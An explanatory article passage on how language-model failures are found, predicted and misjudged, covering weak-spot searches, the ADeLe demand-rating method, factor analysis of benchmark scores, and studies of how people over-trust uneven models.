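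Saban's check was stricter and the result was worse. GPT-5.4-nano classified only 54.7% of sampled tasks as fitting their group's label. The figure was 93% for groups about arithmetic and 30% for parts of the largest group. When GPT-5.4-nano independently classified the type of failure in 15 groups, its answers differed from GPT-5.4's on four, each time over whether the models lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. An office could supply missing knowledge by attaching the right document, but that wouldn't fix bad reasoning.

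A person can test a description more directly. If the description is "misses later corrections", they could write 20 new instances with a correction and 20 similar ones without one. If the description is right, the model should fail far more of the first 20.

### Why a search can't give an everyday failure rate

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the probes in the ProbeLLM search that started from MMLU. The program kept returning to topics where Claude had already failed, so 68% is not the model's error rate on general knowledge questions overall.

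A search for weak spots can greatly overstate a model's everyday failure rate. Suppose a model fails 60% of requests that involve a later correction and 2% of all others, and corrections come up in 1% of an office's requests. Its everyday failure rate is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.6%. If a search spends 80% of its probes on corrections, the failure rate among its probes will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2% = 48.4%.

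An office that knew how often each kind of request came up could reweight the results, but this would only partly correct them. In its narrow mode, the program writes variations on questions the model failed, so its probes about corrections are probably harder than ordinary requests about corrections, which would make the 60% too high as well.

Filtering out tasks that models pass raises the failure rate, just as searching for failures does. Claude Sonnet failed 36% of the tasks in Saban's full collection, but 77% of those left after he removed every task that all four recent models passed.

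The failure rates from separate searches also don't show which model is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of its probes in the search from MMLU and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68%, but the two models answered different questions. The narrow mode supplied 64% of Claude's probes and 37% of Gemini's. Giving Gemini the questions that Claude failed wouldn't be fair either, since Claude would start with a score of zero. A fair comparison needs new questions that weren't selected using either model's failures.

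To estimate how often a weakness affects everyday work, an office has to sample its own work at random. If a search suggests that the model misses corrections made later in a meeting, someone could pick 200 past meetings at random and check the minutes of those that include such a correction. If 30 meetings do, and the model gets the minutes wrong for 12 of them, the weakness causes errors in about 6% of the office's minutes.

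## ADeLe: predicting failure from what a task demands

A search program can find a weak spot only after a model has failed there. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict failures on instances that a model has never attempted. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), appeared in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. A language model first rates the level of various abilities that an instance requires. A program then predicts whether the model being tested will succeed, based on its results on other rated instances.

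### Rating what an instance requires

A *demand level* runs from 0, for an instance that doesn't need the ability, to "5+", for level 5 or above. Each of the 18 rubrics describes the levels and gives three example tasks per level. Eleven rubrics cover skills such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and picking out relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the instance is and how long a person would need for it. A nineteenth figure, calculated without a rubric, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

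Zhou and colleagues want level 4 in logic to be as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. For a question at level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. At level 3, this requires only about three in 1,000 people to be able to answer. But raters work from the wording of the rubrics, not from tests of how many people succeed, so the levels may be less comparable than this definition suggests.

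The minutes of Tuesday's budget meeting can serve as an example. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a re-analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes the levels of several rubrics. A rater might apply three of them like this:

- **Spatial and physical reasoning: 0.** The rubric's example of level 0 is copying text between documents without considering the layout. Writing minutes doesn't require any more spatial reasoning than that.
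- **Knowledge of applied sciences, which include business: 3.** Levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A high-school education should be enough to follow an ordinary budget discussion.
- **Volume: 3.** Level 5 starts at 16 hours of work for a competent person, and each level below it is about a tenth as long, except at the bottom of the scale. Level 3 therefore runs from about ten minutes to an hour and a half.

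These three ratings would be the same if the staff had never moved the report from 3 March to 10 March. The change might raise the rating for attention or for identifying relevant information. If it doesn't affect any rating, ADeLe will make the same prediction for both versions of the meeting, even though a model that misses the change would get only the version with the change wrong.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. According to the task list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, about a third are exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The rest include law school admission questions, olympiad maths, chemistry and reasoning about dates. The team gave the instances to 15 models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models and four small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The models' accuracy ranged from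 10.2% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

### Do people agree with the ratings?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 instances and worked out a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The five people's agreement with one another before they reached the consensus was slightly lower, at 0.83, according to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

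Some of this agreement is easy to reach. On the rubric for understanding other people's minds, both GPT-4o and the human consensus gave a 0 to more than half of the sample, which is little evidence of whether they can tell a 3 from a 4. They also disagreed widely in some cases, such as a question about the results of fertilisation, which the people rated 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o rated 4.

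GPT-4o rated the demands but was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might underrate the demands it can't meet. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. The predictions were almost as good, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o as the rater. It does need a competent rater, because both the agreement with people and the predictions were somewhat worse with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

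### From success rates to an ability profile

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural sciences, the program groups the instances by their demand level for that knowledge and works out the model's success rate at each level. An instance at level 4 might also require level 5 logic, and a failure on it would say little about science. The program therefore leaves out every instance that has a higher rating on any other rubric. It then fits a falling logistic curve, as the MIT study did for task duration:

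P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is how steeply success falls, and *a* is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The model's 18 abilities make up its *ability profile*.

In the preprint, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same.

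Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model that has four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an instance with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the first, third and fourth demands by 1, 3 and 2 levels but falls 2 levels short of the second. They therefore predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. Improving that ability or making the task easier might help, but improving the third ability wouldn't.

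Turning this into a probability requires a rule for combining the four comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that first converts each difference *x* between ability and demand into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For the example, this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The result then depends on how one averages them:

| Rule | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the four | 12% |
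| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Ordinary average | 67% |

The team's explanation of the example treats the weakest ability as decisive, but its formula uses averages. Even the geometric mean, which gives low values more weight, predicts about a 50% chance of success on this instance. With 18 abilities, a single shortfall would affect the result even less. The full formula also includes a term for guessing. Zhou and colleagues got better results with a program that learned from data how the demands combine.

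### Predictions for new tasks and new benchmarks

The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction by checking a series of conditions on the ratings, such as whether logical reasoning is above 3. Each model has its own forest, trained on that model's successes and failures.

Zhou and colleagues measure the predictions by their AUC, which here is the chance that an instance the model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. They tested the predictor on new instances of familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of its training, and then on whole benchmarks left out. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

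| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Bloom's taxonomy plus one difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings of the questions | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The first three rows come from the *Nature* version. Two captions in its supplement appear to swap the last two conditions, so the order here follows the preprint. The last two rows come from the preprint, where ADeLe's figures were almost identical to those in the *Nature* version. Bloom's taxonomy is a set of six educational goals, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas.

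On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicted failures as well as ADeLe did, but its accuracy dropped more on new material. The embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because the forest had learned links between failure and certain topics or wordings that held only in the old ones. Once ADeLe's ratings existed, training a forest on them took four seconds on a laptop, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

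The third row is a harder test of the rubrics. For that predictor, GPT-4o only rated how difficult each question seemed, from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks this rating did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama and achieved four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing. The rubrics add more on familiar tasks. They can also suggest a reason for a predicted failure, which a single difficulty rating can't.

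Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of an office's 100 jobs, and the office wants to review enough of them to catch 16 of the 20 failures. If the predictions for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the office would have to review about 53 jobs at an AUC of 0.747, or about 39 at ADeLe's AUC on familiar tasks.

The predictor is better at estimating the success rate of a group of instances. When it gave a group a certain chance of success, the group's actual success rate differed from that prediction by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks.

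Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUC of 0.881, but that AUC is for familiar tasks, and AUC doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct.

Reasoning models were harder to predict on unfamiliar tasks. In the preprint, the AUC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult instances. If a model passes almost everything, the predictor has few failures to learn from.

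### Familiar, bundled and guessable questions

A model can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Three of the 19 ratings cover such reasons.

The first is familiarity, since a model may have memorised the answer during training. The rubric for atypicality therefore rates how unlikely the instance is to have appeared in places such as textbooks and websites. The rater can't see the developer's training data, so this rating is an educated guess.

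The second is bundling. As with the ten-part projects, ten easy sums that must all be right are much harder to pass than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Volume, the rating for human working time, is meant to capture this. The third is guessing. A random guess is wrong 75% of the time when there are four answer options, and should be wrong close to 100% of the time on an open question.

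A predictor that used only these three ratings had an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Success on common benchmarks is therefore fairly predictable without rating the skills or knowledge they require. But a predictor without these three ratings did almost as well as one with the full set (0.827 and 0.731), so the other ratings must contain much of the same information. In real benchmarks, questions that take longer also tend to require more reasoning, and ADeLe can't fully separate the two.

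The ratings help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61.8% on the easy half of the OlymMATH maths benchmark and 13.3% on the hard half. The reasoning demands were mostly around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. The model's ability is close to these levels, where its curve is steepest, so one extra level can cause a large drop in its score. GPQA, a set of expert science questions that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, places its highest demands on knowledge, while its reasoning demands are mostly around level 3.

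*The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed 2025 paper, tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. Models failed once there were enough discs, and the paper concluded that they weren't really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that adding discs mainly increases the volume of work, while the reasoning demands stay roughly between levels 2 and 4.

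Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as resolving a long-running debate. The ratings make the debate more precise, but the answer still depends on what counts as reasoning. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves in the right order. One could argue that following a procedure correctly for that long is part of reasoning, in which case a failure caused by the number of moves would still be a failure to reason.

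### What model size and step-by-step reasoning improved

Increasing model size mainly raised scores on the five knowledge rubrics, which depended mostly on size and were lower for the small Qwen models. In both the Llama and Qwen families, nearly all abilities improved much less between the two largest models than between smaller ones.

Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, and understanding people's beliefs and intentions. The last result is less certain because only about 300 instances had that as their highest demand. Spatial reasoning seemed to need both a large model and step-by-step reasoning, and the small Qwen models did poorly on it.

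These comparisons are between finished models, which differ in training data and methods as well as in size and reasoning. So they can't show exactly how much a given model would improve if its developer only made it larger or only trained it to reason.

### Inferring hidden abilities from scores

Instead of writing rubrics in advance, a researcher can collect many models' benchmark scores and look for patterns in them. If models that are good at algebra are also good at geometry but not necessarily at poetry, there may be one hidden ability behind the two maths scores and another behind the poetry score. Psychologists have long used this method, called factor analysis, on human test results. In its basic form, the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

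score_ij = Σ_k λ_jk θ_ik + error

where θ_ik is the model's level of hidden ability *k* and λ_jk is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. A program estimates both from the scores, and the researcher then gives each ability a name.

The results can depend on which models are tested. Burnell and colleagues found three hidden abilities in language models, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A few months later, Ilić and Gignac found a single general ability. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differed because the studies sampled different models. Language models also change faster than human populations, so a sample of them can be out of date within a year.

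Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size causes another problem. Large models tend to be better than small ones at almost everything, so in a sample of both, algebra and poetry scores will rise together even if they depend on separate abilities. Factor analysis may then find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects the number of parameters. Scaling laws predict performance from size, but the versions that estimate abilities ignore measurement error and fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

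Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size affects its abilities and those abilities affect its scores, with some random error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after allowing for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. These results aren't comparable with ADeLe's because they concern average scores, while ADeLe predicts performance on single instances.

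| | ADeLe | Factor analysis | Kearns's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the abilities | Rubrics written in advance | Patterns in scores | Patterns in scores, allowing for size |
| Data needed | One model's results on rated instances | Many models' scores | Many models' scores and sizes |
| Effect of adding new models | Existing profiles stay the same | Can change the abilities | Can change the estimates |
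| Main assumption | The rubrics cover what makes tasks hard for a model | Scores that rise together reflect a shared ability | Size affects scores through the abilities |

ADeLe can rate an instance that no model has attempted, which is a practical advantage for someone choosing a model for a particular job. Kearns's approach also requires each model's size, which OpenAI and some other developers don't publish.

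But ADeLe can't detect a weakness that none of its rubrics cover. In the Alice problem, for example, accuracy changed greatly with the numbers of brothers and sisters, although the required reasoning stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one of them correctly. A statistical method, or a tree of weaknesses built from the questions' descriptions, could at least show that accuracy is unusual on a group of such questions.

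The predictions may also not need all 18 rubrics. With only the six most useful ratings, the AUC was 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks. The result on new benchmarks was almost the same as with all 19 ratings. But the most useful ratings vary between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for the Qwen models. A shorter list chosen for one family could therefore work badly for another.

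### Long work, newer models and agents

ADeLe's way of isolating each ability can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. If a question requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, the model will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low. But because the formal science demand is higher, the program counts the failure against the model's formal science ability and leaves the question out of the natural science curve.

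The profiles are also more reliable for some demands than others. Natural science was the highest demand, alone or tied, in 3,785 instances, while verbal expression was the highest in only 290. An office that wants a model to write reports would therefore rely on one of the least certain parts of the profile. Most of the battery is exam-style questions with easily checked answers. Volume was the highest demand at level 5 in just 48 instances, so there is little evidence about work that would take a person days.

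No instance has a rating above 5, which makes the strongest models hard to measure. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the weight in the fit. If a model gets most of the level 5 instances right, its ability score depends heavily on that choice. An ability score of 7 is an extrapolation, because the model has never attempted a level 7 instance. The team proposes a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

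The newest of the 15 original models date from January 2025. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses the ADeLe team's profiles of 21 models, none of them from Anthropic's Claude family. It found a roughly straight upward trend on nearly every ability, and at least one model above level 5 on all of them. For volume, tasks at each level are about ten times as long as those at the level below, so a straight line means that task length grows exponentially, as METR also found. This analysis relies on the same battery and the same extrapolation beyond level 5, and it doesn't test whether ADeLe predicts failures correctly.

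An office could test that on its own work by having a model rate 200 past jobs with known results, training the predictor on half of them, and checking its predictions for the rest. It should also try the single difficulty rating, since the rubrics are worth the extra effort only if they predict failures better or give reasons that turn out to be right.

The published battery contains only text questions, which models answer without tools. Microsoft says ADeLe can be extended to systems that handle images or control robots. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's co-authors, also proposes covering what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. An agent's success also depends partly on its harness, as GPT-5.4's results on Agents' Last Exam showed. The exam's projects make the same demands in every harness, so a predictor for agents would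 also have to take the harness into account.

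## How people judge a model from a few trials

ADeLe's predictor learns from a model's results on thousands of rated instances. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot write meeting minutes has usually seen it do only a few other things, such as drafting an email or explaining a clause in a lease, and has to guess from those. If they guess wrong, they either hand over work that the chatbot does badly or keep work that it does well.

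### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people judge a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing it answer another. They call this the *human generalization function*. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths, but will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

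These guesses affect which questions the model receives. Vafa and colleagues write its performance on the questions people hand over as

performance in use = Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, and t is 1 if the model's answer f(x) is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function h(x | f) gives question x's share of all the questions given to the model. These shares depend on the model because people send it only the questions they expect it to get right, whereas in an ordinary benchmark they are the same for every model.

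As a result, a model that does at least as well as another on every task can still leave its user worse off. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After a few trials, the user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, sends it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. B seems to be good at all maths, so the user sends it all 300 questions, and a third of its answers are wrong.

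B still gives 200 right answers to A's 100, so which model is better depends on how harmful mistakes are. If a right answer adds 1 to a model's value and an unnoticed wrong one subtracts *c*, A's value is 100 and B's is 200 − 100*c*. B is the worse choice whenever *c* is more than 1, which is likely for an engineer calculating loads but less likely for a student checking homework.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question that the other does, provided neither model is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't establish how often people choose questions that cause a reversal.

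### A survey of people's guesses

To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran a survey on Prolific. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for language models.

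Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's mind, so the researchers trained BERT to predict which pairs would, and drew most of the later pairs from the tenth it ranked highest. They collected 18,480 responses this way and added 492 test pairs, each labelled with the majority view of at least eight responses. The resulting 18,972 judgments over 79 tasks therefore cover far more related questions than a random sample would.

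BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81. A predictor given only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60, and one also told whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64 with ten examples in its prompt. People evidently generalise in fairly regular ways, but 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's own ranking, which left out the uncertain cases in the middle.

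Failures affected people's estimates more than successes did. On random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably make people doubt the model's ability in chemistry, while they would learn little from a right answer.

Judging from a few answers is sensible with a person, but it can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about consumption and saving but got a short sum wrong. It also worked out Claire's final position in a football match after some players had swapped places, but not Alice's in an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

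### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. For each question, the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on the model's errors. A person with a given α would hand over a question when b is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives 99%, which suits work where mistakes are very costly. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. Some of the results were:

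| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence by answering enough questions well that people also trust them on questions they get wrong.

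The difference at 99% is very small, though. With so much weight on errors, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. They would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance on those questions, and Alpaca about 61%.

Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the effect of how many errors each model makes. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong. If those levels of trust led people to accept about 60% of each model's wrong answers, they would accept about 12 from the strong model and 36 from the weak one. The results therefore show that people would be no better at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than those of a much weaker model, but they don't show that GPT-4 would mislead people more often. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after one example, and regular users may judge better.

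### Consultants at the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested what happens when professionals use a model on realistic work tasks. The frontier in the title is the line between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't.

The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants worked on 18 tasks within the model's abilities, all part of developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026), the article appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. That version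 reports a quality gain of about 32%.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in the interviews changed it. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

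This shows that capable professionals can accept a model's wrong answer even when most of them would have avoided it on their own. It doesn't show how often that happens, because there was only one such task and the researchers chose it to make the model fail. The introduction may have made consultants rely on GPT-4 more, but it clearly didn't teach them when not to. These results are all for GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

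### Easy questions and unnoticed errors

One natural rule is to trust a model with easy questions and check its answers to hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this rule on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families.

The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities near a given place, answered science questions and did tasks that involved rearranging information, such as shortening an agenda. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage of people expected to fail it. They asked the models each question in 15 different wordings and classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, which covers refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

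Questions that were harder for people were also harder for models, so the rule has some value. But at almost every level of difficulty, errors were too common to ignore. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% correct even at the easiest level. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

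Models trained to follow instructions also avoided fewer questions, but often gave wrong answers instead. Suppose an old model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The new model is more accurate, but a user who believes every answer will believe three times as many wrong ones. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose as fast as errors, so a confident answer to a hard question did not mean that the model could handle it.

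In a separate study, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, and they didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were hard. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams had few enough unnoticed errors to count as safe. Both are simple to verify. Anyone can check that a word uses the right letters, but checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, Spain, takes a map and population figures.

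The same difference exists within a single office task. A secretary can quickly see whether the minutes list everyone who attended, but would have to go back to the transcript to notice a missing decision. A person approving the minutes is therefore much less likely to catch a missing decision than a missing name.

Zhou and colleagues note that experts might catch more errors than their participants, most of whom were not experts, and that their study included no models with advanced reasoning or outside tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

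### Why average quality can mislead

A user can also misjudge a model after reading an accurate benchmark score. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why by comparing the model to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the model has the right answer, and the planks between them are tasks for which it has to infer an answer from nearby tasks. Longer planks sag more, which represents larger errors where the known answers are further apart.

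Suppose the planks are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average plank is 5 metres, but short planks make up only a fifth of the distance. The average length weighted by distance walked is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average of up to 6 metres would decide to cross based on the 5-metre figure, then experience an average above that limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the pylons supporting the planks stand at random distances, the average gap a walker experiences is twice the ordinary average.

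In the full model, a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X has an expected squared error of

d(X − d) / X

The expected error is zero at a pylon and largest midway between two pylons. The user gains 1 − error/q from each task, where q is the user's tolerance for error and is low when mistakes matter a lot. If pylons are placed at random, with an average of λ per unit of distance, the average error is 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell good tasks from bad ones should therefore use the model only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

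A user who knew the model's expected error on every task would do much better by giving it only the tasks worth giving it. Gans's formulas imply that when using the model for every task gains nothing on average, this user would give it about 61% of tasks and gain about a third as much as from a perfect model.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the planks to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. Gans concludes that larger models are better on average but just as uneven, which would fit the steady progress across job tasks and the continuing reports of surprising failures. However, every plank is now shorter than 6 metres, so none of them is a concern for this walker. The unevenness also stays the same only because the new pylons follow the same pattern as the old ones. Developers can instead target the longest gaps, and Gans finds that this becomes relatively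 more worthwhile as models grow.

The paradox also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the bridge. If developers train their models most heavily on the most common requests, fewer tasks will fall in long gaps than the example suggests, and a benchmark could even make a model look worse than it is in use. Gans's paper is theoretical and has no data on how users' tasks are spread.

### What users can learn from experience

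Gans describes learning to use a model as drawing a map of where it is reliable. Each answer the user checks gives information about that task and, to a lesser degree, about similar ones. A cautious user hands over a task only when the estimated error, plus a safety margin, is within the error the user will tolerate.

The map fills in quickly for narrow work. If an office always uses the same template for minutes, a user can learn a lot about how the model will handle the next set from a few checked examples. Open-ended tasks can differ in many ways at once, so each check covers only a small part of the map. In the best case, where the user always tests the task they are least sure about, the greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* checks falls roughly in proportion to γ/*t*, where γ is the most information that *t* checks could provide about the whole map. When tasks have less in common,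 γ grows faster with *t*, so the uncertainty falls more slowly.

Cautious users can also get stuck in what Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose an office stops using a model to write meeting minutes after several bad results, and the next version writes them well. The office won't find out, because it no longer uses the model for that task. Retesting a few old failures after each release would solve this.

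The old map may not be safe to keep using with a new version. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, but in the 2023 survey of 25 language tasks, GPT-4 did slightly worse than ChatGPT on two of the five tasks on which both were tested.

Chance can also mislead users. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) describes how 12 models were tested as tools for automating assessment, each in three runs. Several models were flawless in the runs they finished but failed completely on at least one. A user who tried such a model only once could easily have seen a perfect result.

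Users would need to test a model less if it could tell them when it was likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success on tasks. All of the models were overconfident, but most distinguished the tasks they would complete from those they would fail better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. After seeing their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others didn't. A model's stated confidence may therefore help users decide what to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to replace checking.

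### Why are models uneven?

In Gans's account, models fail at tasks for which they have seen few examples. This fits the cipher experiments, in which GPT-4 decoded text far better when the cipher used a common shift than when it used a rare one. The account implies that training a model on more examples of a task it does badly should fix the weakness.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models learn mostly from what people write, and people seldom write down how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach. Developers' benchmarks rarely test these abilities, so the weakness can go unnoticed. If they are right, more text would help less than recordings of people thinking aloud, eye-tracking data, or measurements of brain activity.

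One example is a web app for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro couldn't reliably build it from a single prompt. They could write code for a working board but most often set up illegal positions. Claude Code had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions, but kept repeating an approach that had failed.

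Mineault and colleagues also compare the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of a fatal error were constant throughout a task, the first would be about 0.3 times the second. The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, while the task length at 50% success rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people, the ratio is 0.04. The researchers think people do relatively well on long tasks because they notice and correct their own errors. But the ratio would also be low if tasks of the same length varied greatly in difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence for this explanation. Nobody has yet shown that training on the proposed data would make a leading model less uneven.

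Uneven performance can also appear in a task with a simple rule and unlimited examples. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which each board has five slots containing numbers. The odds for the next board depend on the earlier boards and on whether the sum in slot 1 is low, middle or high. The trained networks had learned mainly what the predictions required. A simple program could read the sum for slot 1 from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the sums for the other slots only 5–10% of the time.

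The networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set, but their predicted odds were off by about 25 percentage points on some specially constructed sequences of boards. They also tended to misread boards where the slot 1 sum was close to a boundary between categories. Someone who tried a few ordinary boards would probably have seen no errors. Giving the networks the exact sums removed most of the misreadings but not every failure. Tsiokos leaves open whether large language models behave the same way.

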